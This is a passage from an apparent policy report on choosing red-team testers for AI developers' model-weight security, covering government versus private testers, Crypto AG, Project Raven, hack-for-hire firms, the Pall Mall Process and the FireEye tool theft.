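Some of the methods that matter most against OC5 also fall outside the British scheme. The guide gives physical attacks as an example of scenarios that may be beyond a CBEST test, and suggests that firms explore them separately. The EU regulation does list physical penetration among the skills testers need. An AI developer would want testers with at least that skill, since a state might tamper with its servers or send someone into its data centre.

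The legal minimum is also small by state standards. Three testers working for 12 weeks put in about 0.7 person-years, half as much as the six-person team in the earlier example. The Bank of England's guide acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore limits that testers must respect. A supervisor could require a larger team and a longer attack, but the testers would still lack a state's tools and legal powers.

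## Whether private testers avoid the distrust of government testers

A developer could accept the kind of supervision that banks accept but still want to keep an intelligence agency out of its network, and hire a private firm because it expects to trust the firm more. Distrust of an agency includes at least four fears: that the agency will keep the flaws it finds for its own use, copy data, leave itself a way back in, or gain leverage over the company. There seems to be no public record of an agency doing any of this to an AI developer during a test.

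### Four fears and what a contract does about them

The fear that government testers will keep quiet about the flaws they find mostly concerns zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A zero-day in a developer's login gateway works against everyone who runs the same gateway, including an agency's foreign targets, so the agency has a reason to keep it secret. A password left in a script is useful only against that developer, and only until someone changes it. A firm that only does testing has no targets of its own, and its contract can require it to report every flaw to the client and the software's maker.

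This reduces the fear but doesn't remove it, because the client can't easily discover a flaw that the testers don't report. Suppose the firm could sell an unreported zero-day for $1 million, its contract limits its liability to its $500,000 fee, and the client has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is at most $50,000. The risk of losing other clients after a scandal gives the firm a much stronger reason to be honest, with or without the clause.

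The clause can also lead the client to mistake an incomplete report for a complete one, because a former NSA operator is not allowed to report a classified flaw, whatever her employer has signed.

Copying is easier to prevent. The developer can make the testers work on machines that it owns and keeps, and record every session, so that they can take away little except what they remember. A clause requiring the firm to delete its copies is weaker, because nobody can prove that the copies were deleted. The same precautions would work against an agency's testers if the agency accepted them, but an agency may have more reason to look for information beyond what the test requires. The Cipher Brief article argues that the American government should learn about developers' internal models, including those never meant for release, because Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than American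 officials do.

Private testers can have their own reasons to copy things, such as a job offer from a competitor. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, compromised credentials and lingering access among their seven categories of risk. Their paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so these risks remain even when officials are kept out.

A developer can deal with leftover access largely by itself. It can ask the team for a list of every account, program and changed setting, compare the list with its own logs, replace the passwords the team could have seen and rebuild the machines the team touched. The contract entitles the developer to the list and lets it complain if the list is incomplete. Rebuilding a machine works equally well whoever attacked it, so the fear of leftover access gives little reason to prefer a firm to an agency. The exception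 is an implant in firmware, which can survive a rebuild. An agency is more likely than a firm to have one, and the developer might have to replace the hardware to be sure the implant is gone.

A firm differs most from an agency in how much leverage its findings give it over the developer. An agency belongs to a government that may also buy the developer's models, control its exports and regulate it. An official who knows that a team reached the model weights in three days could use that against the developer in an unrelated dispute. A firm has no such powers, though it may charge more once it knows the developer's network better than its rivals do. But the developer's contract with the firm can't stop the government from learning what the firm knows, because a court could order the firm to hand over its report.

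### What the developer gains by being the customer

A developer that hires a firm gets several rights that it would probably not get from an agency. It sets the scope of the test, so it can keep the testers away from its training data. It owns the findings and can show them to anyone, which it could not do with classified results. It can sue the firm for breaking the contract. It can also switch to one of many other security firms, whereas any one country has very few agencies that could do this work.

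The right to sue a testing firm has limited use, because the developer has to discover the breach, prove it, and accept that a trial may expose its weaknesses. Suing an agency would be harder still, because governments are immune from many claims and can refuse to produce secret evidence. Even after a change of supplier, the old firm's testers still remember the developer's network.

These rights give the developer some control over the firm. They protect the developer from the state only to the extent that the firm is independent of the state.

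### Ties between a firm and the state

A firm that employs many former intelligence operators is unlikely to be wholly independent of the government that trained them. Many such firms also sell to that government. TrustedSec, for example, trains the US military's Cyber Protection Teams. Such contracts are ordinary, but a client should ask how much of the firm's income comes from them. If a firm earns 60% of its revenue from the Pentagon and 3% from one AI developer, its managers will be much more willing to disappoint the developer than the Pentagon.

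The presidential memorandum of August 2026 could tie private testers more closely to the government, because it invites private firms to hack foreign criminal groups under federal control. According to Just Security, the memorandum's definition of these groups covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly under one's direction. If the intelligence agencies can't clearly show a link to a government, officials are to assume that the group is a permissible target. A red-team firm that joined this programme would have its own targets to hack, so it would have the same reason as a government agency to keep secret a zero-day that it found in a client's software. A developer should ask whether a firm takes part, although the firm may not be free to answer.

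Clearances give the state influence over individual testers. A tester who hopes to return to classified work needs the government to keep judging her fit for it, so she may hesitate to refuse officials a favour. American clearance rules don't generally require her to report a domestic client's weaknesses, but if officials asked her about them informally, the client would probably never find out.

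Reserve service ties testers to the government more directly. A tester might spend her weekdays attacking an AI developer's network and one weekend a month in a military cyber unit. Even if she leaves the client's documents at the office, she will remember what she learned about its network, and an officer may ask her questions that her civilian contract forbids her to answer.

Governments can also compel a testing firm to cooperate. American courts can order the firm to produce documents and can sometimes forbid it to tell the developer. The contract can require the firm to contest such orders and to warn the developer where the law allows. It helps more if the developer keeps all the records and the firm holds very little, because the government then has to send its order to the developer, which at least knows about it.

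A client has no documents that would show whether a tester is still loyal to his former agency. A tester who spent fifteen years at an agency may believe that it ought to know how exposed the client's weights are, and tell a former colleague. He would be betraying his client but not his country, so a background check that looks for foreign spies would not identify him as a risk.

Some developers have close ties to the same government. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google are among the companies with Pentagon agreements to supply AI for classified systems. These developers can hardly reject a testing firm merely because it also sells to the Pentagon. They may still want to decide what officials see, which is easier when they supply a finished model than when an agency's team is inside their network.

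### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, is the best-documented case of states secretly controlling a private security supplier. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the firm sold to well over 100 countries, which allegedly did not know that American and West German intelligence could read their messages. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half the firm from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994.

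American influence on the firm began well before that purchase. The National Security Archive (2020) describes a "gentlemen's understanding" that reportedly grew out of a 1951 meeting between the firm's owner, Boris Hagelin, and the American cryptographer William Friedman. A customer who checked the firm's ownership in 1960 would have found that it belonged to a private businessman, with no sign of the CIA.

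GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, describes how Crypto AG's former head of research and development went to the federal police in 1977. He said German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office did not get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later, it concluded that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the claim, although the machine's circuitry did not match the user documentation.

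The question came up again after Iran imprisoned Hans Bühler, one of the firm's sales engineers, for nine months and accused him of spying. In 1994, the Swiss police questioned him and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe alleged tampering, and the police ended the inquiry without establishing who owned the firm. Gizmodo reports that most former employees apparently had no idea. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 but did not tell the country's political leaders. It was collecting technical details so that it could read the messages too.

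A client that interviews a red-team firm's staff and checks its ownership could therefore miss state control. Hiring a firm from a neutral country offers little protection. GPDel points out that Switzerland's neutral image makes Swiss companies attractive cover for foreign services, and that Swiss law allows them to use this cover if the Swiss service takes part in order to collect information about other countries.

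Inspection seems to have worked better. GPDel believes Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and stresses that the authorities could test what they bought and even influence its design. (Swissinfo reports that the firm never supplied them with any encryption devices, apparently omitting the word "weak".) An AI developer can do something similar by recording everything the testers do on its own machines. Such recording would not have helped most of Crypto AG's customers, who bought a finished product from abroad.

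The case shows that states can secretly own a security supplier for decades, but not how often they do. It became public because journalists obtained secret American and German accounts of the operation, and similar operations may exist that have not leaked. There is also no count of the suppliers that investigators have examined and cleared.

Crypto AG was also an unusual business because one weak design could expose many customers for years with no further work at the customer's end. A state that controlled a red-team firm would have to steal from each client separately and risk getting caught each time, although each client would already have given the firm's testers access.

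Suspicion is also hard to disprove. A Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald reports that two companies bought most of Crypto AG's assets, and that both denied any continuing link with an intelligence service. The chief executive of one, CyOne Security, had run Crypto AG for nearly two decades while the CIA owned it. His history justifies asking questions, but the company's denial can't settle them, because a firm still controlled by an intelligence service would also deny it.

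### Firms with ties to foreign services

An American developer might reject a firm whose founders served in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, but hire one whose founders served in the NSA. If it objects because veterans stay loyal to their former agency and reservists return to service, that objection applies to both firms. A French developer could reasonably see the NSA veterans as a foreign risk.

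A client applying a consistent standard would ask every firm who owns and finances it, which governments buy from it, which authorities can give it orders, and which of its testers are reservists or hold clearances. The answers can justify treating firms differently. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, whereas an American firm can contest many official demands in court. But a firm from a friendly country that keeps its investors secret may be a worse choice than one that discloses its government contracts.

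The choice also depends on whom the developer fears. A developer that mainly fears Chinese theft might tolerate some risk that the NSA learns about its weaknesses. A developer that mainly fears its own government might prefer a foreign firm, but would then give a foreign government a better chance of learning about those weaknesses.

### When the client pays for the verdict

Private testing creates its own reason for distrust because the company being tested pays the testers. The company can narrow the test by excluding the landlord's network or by starting the team from an account with few permissions. It can ask the testing firm to soften the draft report, and the firm may agree because it wants next year's contract. The company also owns the report, so it can withhold it.

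A developer that can withhold reports can mislead the public even if every tester is honest, because it can commission several tests and publish only the most favorable result. Suppose it commissions three independent tests, and each team has a 50% chance of reaching the weights. There is an 87.5% chance that at least one team will fail, and the developer can publish that result alone. Even if each team has an 80% chance of success, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will fail.

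A government testing agency doesn't need the developer's fee, but its government may still want good results for a model it has installed on its own classified systems.

Commercial interests can also affect advice about which tests the industry should buy. One example is Irregular's role in the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who disclose it unusually fully. They list recommendations that match services the firm sells, including red-team specifications, audit protocols and security standards, and state that co-authors Lahav and Omer Nevo are founders and shareholders. Irregular's researchers also helped design the workshop and reviewed other authors' contributions.

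To offset this, RAND asked the paper's independent reviewers to check the evidence for the recommendations and to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts. None of the reviewers had a financial interest in an organisation that the recommendations could affect. The review makes it less likely that an unsupported recommendation survived, but it can't show how the priorities would have ranked if people without a conflict had designed the workshop. RAND also ran the review itself, though its own researchers had helped to write the paper.

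Irregular also sells to governments, so it could hope to win some of the government-led red teaming that the agenda prefers to commercial alternatives. That makes the agenda's preference less credible than if it clearly ran against Irregular's interest. But the agenda's readers know about the conflict and the review, while someone who reads a developer's summary of a private test usually has neither a disclosure nor an outside reviewer to rely on.

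### Remedies for the conflicts

Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, keeping audits separate from advice and giving government the power to make spot checks. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the consulting services that American accounting firms can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for red teams would stop a firm from selling repairs for the weaknesses it finds. It would also prevent the people who know those weaknesses best from helping to fix them, unless it let them explain their findings and retest.

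The remedies address different problems, and some make another problem worse.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing firms regularly | Softening reports to keep a client | More people learn how to reach the weights |
| Payment through a third party | Rewarding lenient testers | The client can still restrict access |
| Data held only by the client | Copying, and secret orders to the firm | The client can bury the report more easily |
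| Two competing teams | Missing or withholding a flaw | Higher cost, and shared blind spots |
| Results copied to a regulator | Burying the report | A public body learns about the weaknesses |

Developers could pay through a third party, such as a common fund that assigns a firm to each of them and fixes the fee in advance. The firm would then have less reason to please the developer it attacks. It would still have to please the fund, so the developers shouldn't control the fund's board. Gekker and colleagues also want incentives that reward thorough discovery. A bonus for each distinct route to the weights would work better than one for every flaw, which could tempt testers to report one weakness as several.

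If two teams work without seeing each other's results, the client can estimate how many weaknesses both missed. For example, if the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the first team found two-thirds of the second team's weaknesses. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are 30 in total. Together the teams found 25 different ones, so they missed about five. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap.

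Competition also gives some protection against a firm that a state secretly controls, since a rival may report a flaw that the firm withheld. The client could then repair the flaw, even without knowing whether the other firm hid it or missed it. The protection is stronger if the teams come from different backgrounds, since two groups of NSA veterans could share habits and loyalties.

Keeping the data with the client conflicts with copying results to a regulator. The Bank of England compromises by letting the tested firm remove system names and network addresses from the report it submits. An AI regulator could also reserve the right to read the full report on the developer's premises without taking a copy. Inspectors could then check that the developer had removed only technical details, not embarrassing findings.

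### Whom the public should trust

The developer wants testers who won't misuse their access, so a firm that never discloses anything may suit it perfectly. But the public wants to know whether someone could steal the weights and whether the developer has fixed the vulnerability, which it can't learn from such a firm.

Government testing doesn't automatically serve the public better. If the results are classified, citizens learn as little from them as from a private report that the client withholds. Elected leaders may not learn much either. SecurityWeek reports that the Swiss government heard about the Crypto AG arrangement only in late 2019, about 26 years after its intelligence service found out. People in other countries who use an American model have even less reason to rely on an American agency's private assurance.

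A developer that publishes the result of a private test could name the firm and say who chose and paid it. It could also report what access the team started with, which systems the test left out, whether the team reached its goal, and whether a retest confirmed the repairs. The developer would have to tell a regulator about each test before the attack began, so that it could not publish only the flattering ones. Gekker and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which some readers get more detail than others, and argue that trade secrets should not limit the scope of assessments.

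The public could probably trust a private team that reports to a regulator more than a team that reports only to its client or an agency that reports only in secret. The regulator doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it can question the testers. For a developer that fears its own government, reporting to a regulator would bring back some of the risk it hoped to avoid by hiring a firm, but how much depends on who receives the results. A civilian regulator has no foreign targets, so it has no use of its own for a zero-day, and the law that entitles it to the results could forbid it to pass technical details to an intelligence agency.

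## How red teams differ from intrusion vendors and hack-for-hire firms

Red teams, intrusion vendors and hack-for-hire firms can employ the same kinds of people and use the same tools. The difference is whether the owner of the attacked system consented to the attack. A former NSA operator who emails an engineer to steal a password is red-teaming if the developer that owns the account gave written permission, but hacking for hire if a rival company paid her to do it without the developer's consent.

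| Who pays | Whose system | Did the owner consent? | What the work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer | Its own | Yes | Red teaming |
| A government | Its own ministry's | Yes | Red teaming |
| A rival company | The developer's | No | Hacking for hire |
| A government | A foreign journalist's phone | No | An intrusion vendor's work |

The consent test applies to each attack, so one firm can do more than one kind of work. It doesn't determine whether an attack is legal. A company that helps its own government spy abroad attacks people who have not consented, but it may not break any law at home. Someone who sells exploits may never attack anyone, so a client needs to know who buys the exploits and whom the buyers attack.

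### Project Raven

Project Raven, an operation for the United Arab Emirates, is the best-documented case of former American operators hacking people without their consent. American officials later cited it when they restricted foreign work by former intelligence staff. Reuters first reported the operation, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

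The operation began inside CyberPoint, an American company that worked for the Emirati government from about 2009. Some of its employees helped defend Emirati networks, while a separate group, the Raven Team, trained and supported an Emirati agency in breaking into devices. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), many of the team had worked in American intelligence, and some still held clearances. CyberPoint had the State Department's approval for this work, and the last agreement barred the team from hacking Americans or American companies. Lori Stroud, a former NSA contractor, told Reuters in 2019 that when she arrived she was told in one briefing that the mission was purely defensive, and in another straight afterwards that it was offensive.

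In late 2015, the Emirati government began moving the contracts to DarkMatter, a local competitor. According to a sworn statement in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, DarkMatter lacked the expertise to hack anyone, so it hired CyberPoint's managers, including Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, by offering them more pay and a larger hacking budget. In January 2016, they were working for the same government in the same building and at the same terminals, but they no longer had American permission.

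That May, Baier paid an American company about $750,000 for an exploit that broke into smartphones without the owner clicking on anything. As delivered, it triggered a visible notification on the phone and collected no data, so a red team could have used it almost unchanged to show a client that its phones were vulnerable. DarkMatter's staff modified it and added malware, ways to avoid detection and a hidden route for sending data out. They called the result KARMA.

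KARMA became much less effective in September 2016, when the maker updated the phone's software. In October, Baier paid a different American company more than $1.3 million for a package that included a more advanced exploit. The new system, KARMA 2, got into the targeted phone in 90% to 95% of attempts until another update in August 2017. Staff supervised by the three men used the two systems in thousands of operations. They also targeted the relatives, employees and associates of their main targets. Packet Storm's *DOJ fines NSA hackers who assisted UAE in attacks on dissidents* reports that the Emirates used the project to spy on human rights activists, politicians and dissidents.

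In September 2021, American prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break arms export law and conspiring to commit computer hacking and access device fraud, which covers the use of stolen passwords and login tokens. The men admitted the facts, and prosecutors agreed to put the case on hold for three years and then drop it if the men kept to the terms. SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme* reports that the Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind.

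Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. They also gave up American security clearances for life, promised never to work for Emirati security bodies again, and needed prosecutors' approval for any job that involved hacking or teaching it. The State Department separately barred Baier for three years from business covered by its arms export rules, noting that it would have refused permission for some of what he did.

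Each man paid the minimum that the Justice Department calculated he had earned from DarkMatter after American income tax. This is a weak deterrent, because anyone with some chance of not getting caught can still expect to make money if the fine only takes back the earnings. A conviction or the loss of a clearance, however, could be a much heavier penalty.

According to the sworn statement, Gericke had served in the military and never worked in American intelligence, although some news reports call all three men former intelligence operatives.

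### When a participant could have seen the change

People on the Raven Team had several chances to notice what they were part of.

| When | Sign | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | A second briefing described offensive work | The people under attack had not consented |
| Before 2016 | Regular training explained that the work was lawful only under American approval | Permission depended on the company's agreement |
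| December 2015 to February 2016 | CyberPoint's staff and lawyers warned them, in writing and in person, that anyone who moved would need a new licence | The same work at DarkMatter would be illegal without one |
| January and February 2016 | DarkMatter's managers kept using CyberPoint's protected information, although some CyberPoint employees objected | The new employer ignored limits it knew about |
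| From 2016 | Staff opened hundreds of accounts under false identities | Little by itself, since red teams also hide who they are |
| 2017 | Stroud found an American among the targets | Even the original agreement had ruled this out |

The earliest warning sign was that the targets had not consented, but Stroud told Reuters that she turned against the project because it targeted Americans. Her earlier acceptance is understandable, because the NSA's foreign targets don't consent either. Intelligence operators learn to ask whether the right authority has approved a target. At DarkMatter, the Emirati agency that approved the targets was also the customer.

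A red-team firm that hires former operators should train them to check whether the target's owner has signed a permission for the test. Testers should be able to see the signed permission before they attack, and to refuse without losing their jobs if it doesn't cover the target. If their team moves to a new employer, they must check the permission again, even if they keep the same office and colleagues.

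### Hacking for private customers

Hack-for-hire firms break into systems for private customers, who often want an advantage in a lawsuit or business dispute. Many customers go through private investigators, which makes it hard to prove who ordered a theft. Aviram Azari, an Israeli investigator, sold his clients "projects" that he described as intelligence gathering. He pleaded guilty in New York in 2022 to conspiracy to commit computer hacking and other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023. The hackers he paid targeted climate activists and critics of Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed.

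In 2020, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked BellTroX, a small company in Delhi, to attacks on thousands of people and hundreds of institutions. The targets included American groups that campaigned against ExxonMobil over climate change. The researchers could not establish who paid for the attacks. BellTroX's owner, Sumit Gupta, denied wrongdoing. American prosecutors had charged him in 2015 in a case about private investigators who paid for access to other people's email accounts.

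Reuters reported in 2023 that another Indian company, Appin, began by teaching computer skills and later sold hacking to investigators, companies and governments. Reuters also traced former Appin employees to other hacking firms, including BellTroX. Appin's co-founder, Rajat Khare, denies any involvement in hacking for hire. If Reuters is right, a company that teaches security can move into stealing email with much the same staff.

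The two also deliver different products. A red team reports a system's weaknesses to its owner, while a hack-for-hire firm gives the owner's private messages to an outsider. A tester should ask who owns the files she has taken if her client is more interested in their contents than in how she reached them.

### Spyware makers under American ownership

Spyware makers sell mostly to governments, and some now belong to the same American investors as security firms. The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners (2023) announced that it had bought a significant stake in REDLattice, a Virginia company. GovConWire describes the stake as controlling, and reports that REDLattice has researched software flaws and developed cyber tools for defence, national security and commercial customers since 2012.

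AE Industrial has also bought the Israeli spyware maker Paragon, according to *AE Industrial Partners*, a company profile by the Business and Human Rights Centre. PrivSource's *AE Industrial Partners Acquires Israeli Spyware Vendor Paragon*, an entry in a database of company deals, gives a price of about $500 million that could rise to $900 million. The entry describes Paragon's founders as former Israeli intelligence officers and mentions a plan to merge Paragon with REDLattice. It is unclear whether the merger went ahead, how many of REDLattice's staff came from intelligence agencies, and whether REDLattice sells red-team tests.

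An investor that owns both a testing firm and a spyware maker would gain if the spyware maker turned a flaw found by the testers into a product, though common ownership doesn't show that the two companies share staff or secrets. A client that checks only the company named in its contract would miss the shared ownership. The testing firm may also change owners after the client signs, so the contract should let the client end the work and recover its data if that happens.

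### Hard cases

A firm that tests AI developers and also sells exploits to governments would be both a red team and an intrusion vendor, because the developers consent to its attacks but the people whom those governments hack do not. There seems to be no public example of such a firm. Any testing firm could be tempted to sell a zero-day that it finds, but this one would already have the customers. DarkMatter's purchases show that a single exploit can cost more than the $500,000 fee in the earlier example of a testing contract, although a flaw in a gateway might sell for much less than one that gives access to millions of phones.

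A firm could separate the two businesses by giving them different staff, computers and managers, and by promising to report every flaw that its testers find. The client would still have to trust the owner, who profits from both. A large stock of exploits also attracts dishonest employees, as the theft at Trenchant, the hacking unit of an American defence contractor, showed. A developer that can hire other good firms has little reason to accept these risks.

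A firm that attacks only consenting clients is a red team by the consent test, even if it buys a zero-day from a broker, uses it on a client and never reports it to the software's maker. But the broker may also sell the flaw to a spyware maker, and the client's payment helps keep the broker in business. The consent test doesn't account for the harm to other users of the software, because the red team never attacked them. A client that cares about those users can insist that the red team simulate the zero-day instead, which costs less and supports no broker.

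In the last case, a client wants the team to attack someone else. If an AI developer asks its testers to find out how well a rival protects its model weights, the job is hacking for hire because the rival has not consented. This is true even if the developer is a respectable company, promises to delete what the team finds, and intends to warn the rival afterwards.

A supplier is a more tempting target because its weaknesses endanger the client. Suppose the team finds a password on the developer's server for the network of the company that maintains its cooling equipment. The developer can authorize the team to take the password, since it is stored on the developer's machine, but only the maintenance company can authorize the team to use it. The team should stop there and report that the route exists. The developer's contract might entitle it to audit the maintenance company, but a right to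 inspect documents and premises doesn't normally include permission to break into systems.

Clients can also ask a red team to attack systems they don't control, either by accident or in disguise. A list of 200 internet addresses may include one that the developer gave up last year and that now belongs to a stranger, and a dishonest client could slip in a rival's address. The firm should therefore check who controls each address before attacking it.

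### What the Pall Mall Process asks of firms

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers-for-hire, and about 100 countries have bought such capabilities, according to British intelligence (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). Red teams need some of the same capabilities, so the founding declaration recognises a need for their "legitimate and responsible development and use" (Pall Mall Process, 2024).

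The first code, Pall Mall Process (2025), is voluntary and addresses states. Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) helps the code's supporters apply export law to commercial intrusion tools. After the first code, Britain and France turned to companies, consulting people in and around the trade between 20 November and 22 December 2025 (UK government, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, 2025). techUK passed the invitation on to vulnerability researchers and exploit developers in *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025). Of the 68 responses, 27 came from private industry.

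Fourteen governments, including the United States, endorsed the resulting guidelines for industry on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries had sent representatives to the conference. Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion capabilities should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. They should also "consider" remedies for victims. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) adds that companies should continue to monitor who can use their tools. The Greek report *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* (Dnews) notes that the guidelines also cover brokers, resellers and investors, and that contracts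 should forbid customers to pass the tools on without approval.

A red team that writes its own exploits develops intrusion capabilities, so the guidelines could apply to it. It should find most of them easy to follow, because vetting a customer largely means checking that the customer owns the systems it wants attacked. It is unclear whether the guidelines treat consented testing as a separate category. According to the French foreign ministry, the guidelines don't challenge uses that states consider legitimate in areas such as national security and cybersecurity. That wording could cover testing, but it depends on what states consider legitimate, not on whether the systems' owners consent. The Emirati government presumably considered Raven legitimate too, although the guidelines' request to stop sales in cases of serious misuse could have applied to the companies that sold exploits to Raven.

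Critics wanted the process to do more. Natalia Krapiva of the rights group Access Now told Starks that civil society had asked for stricter checks on customers and for mandatory kill switches, which would let a maker disable its tool. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former United Nations special rapporteur, told Panagiotopoulos that the process encourages further use of spyware by treating it as normal. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, defends the process's method of bringing a few like-minded states together to work on a narrow problem, and says the talks started new debates inside governments.

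For a developer choosing a red team, a firm's support for the guidelines is weak evidence of good conduct. The guidelines carry no penalties, and Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Starks that there is no real mechanism for reporting how countries carry out their commitments. The Record reported in 2025 that participating companies such as NCC Group and Thales were not the vendors causing concern. Israel and India, home to Paragon and BellTroX, had not joined by July 2026. The developer can make the useful parts of the guidelines enforceable in court by copying them into its contract, and could start with a ban on passing tools or findings to anyone else.

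### Private hacking for the US government

In August 2026, three months before the American government endorsed the guidelines, a presidential memorandum invited private firms to hack foreign criminal groups. The government has authorised this work, but it is not red teaming because the targets will not have consented. It resembles the licensed phase of Project Raven, except that the customer is the firm's own government.

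According to Just Security, the memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. It doesn't exclude operations run by AI agents. The article, by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends limiting such agents to a narrower set of targets, testing them on realistic simulated networks, keeping logs that nobody can alter and strengthening penalties for negligent contractors.

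A firm that joins the programme could end up using the same agents against criminals and clients, which would make mistakes more dangerous. An agent set up to attack a ransomware gang may have orders to destroy data or disable machines, and an employee could start it by mistake on the network of a client that agreed only to an ordinary test. Separate systems for the two kinds of work would reduce this risk. A criminal group that the firm has attacked may also try to retaliate, and the firm's records of its clients' weaknesses would be an obvious target.

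### Questions to ask before hiring

A developer can learn a good deal about a firm's other business by asking:

1. Does the firm, its owner or any company under the same owner sell exploits, spyware or hacking services? Who buys them?
2. Has it attacked anyone without the consent of the system's owner in the past five years, including for a government?
3. What happens to a zero-day that its testers find or buy? Who decides, and how soon does the software's maker hear about it?
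4. Do any of the people on this test also work on offensive contracts, and do they use the same tools and computers?
5. How does the firm check that a client controls every system on its list?
6. Can a tester see the signed permission, and can she refuse a target without losing pay?
7. Will the firm tell the client if it is sold, or if it takes on offensive work during the contract?

Secrecy may prevent a firm from answering the second and fourth questions in full. The developer can't tell whether such a firm is protecting lawful government work or hiding something worse, so it may prefer a firm that can answer them.

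The fifth question is the easiest to check. The developer can add to its draft list an address it owns but has registered under another company's name, then see whether the firm asks about it before the test begins. A firm that attacks the address without asking would probably also attack one that the developer doesn't own.

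## Security firms as espionage targets and the FireEye theft

A red-team firm that refuses offensive work can still help an intruder if someone steals its tools or its clients' reports. The best-documented theft of this kind happened in 2020 at FireEye, an American security company that had run red-team tests for more than 15 years and investigated break-ins at other organisations.

### The break-in

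In late November 2020, FireEye's staff looked into a minor alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but this employee hadn't registered a second phone.

More than 100 employees then worked almost around the clock for weeks. They found that the intruders had gone after particular people and information, "as if following collection requirements", and had taken red-team tools. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had got in. When its investigators ran out of other leads, they examined a server running Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. They took the software apart and found malicious code in its updates. FireEye was therefore one of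 the victims of the SolarWinds campaign, which it made public on 13 December.

Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) counts nine federal agencies and 100 companies among the organisations the hackers infiltrated. According to Mandia, the victims did not know they had been breached until the police or a business partner told them. If FireEye needed 100 specialists and some luck to understand its own break-in, a firm with 30 testers could lose its files and never find out.

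FireEye at first blamed only "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities", though a person familiar with the case told Fortune (2020) that investigators suspected hackers close to the Russian government. In January 2021, American officials called the SolarWinds campaign "likely of Russian origin", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). On 15 April, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with high confidence. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) also blamed the SVR for stealing red-team tools from an unnamed American security company. Russia denied involvement.

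### What the intruders took

FireEye (2020) said the stolen tools ranged from simple reconnaissance scripts to whole frameworks similar to Cobalt Strike. It had already released many of them publicly. Some were public tools that it had altered to avoid basic detection, and it had written others itself. None contained a zero-day, and the company did not expect the theft to improve the attacker's abilities much.

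FireEye also published rules that security software could use to recognise the tools. NSFOCUS, another security company, counted 311, and by February Mandia put the number of countermeasures at more than 500. FireEye included a list of 16 known flaws that organisations should fix to make the tools less effective. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, wrote that FireEye had done more than it had to.

Publishing the rules presumably made FireEye's own tests harder to run, because any client that installed them could now detect its testers. The rules were also less useful against a careful thief. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye's Red Team Tools* warns that attackers can easily change many of the traces such rules detect.

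CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) said in December 2020 that the agency had received no reports of the stolen tools being misused, and Mandia knew of none in February 2021. That April, the U.S. Treasury warned only of what might happen if the SVR used or published the tools. No report of misuse seems to have become public since. But a FireEye tool that was a slightly altered version of a public one would look much like the original, so investigators could find it after a break-in without realising that it came from FireEye.

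### How much the absence of zero-days helped

The stolen tools may have caused no visible damage because they contained no zero-days. They exploited only known flaws, which careful organisations could protect themselves against, but many had not. *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach* (Paturi, 2021) reports that the security company Qualys found 7.5 million instances of vulnerability to the tools among its 15,700 customers, or about 480 per customer. Five flaws, the oldest from 2016, accounted for more than 99% of these instances.

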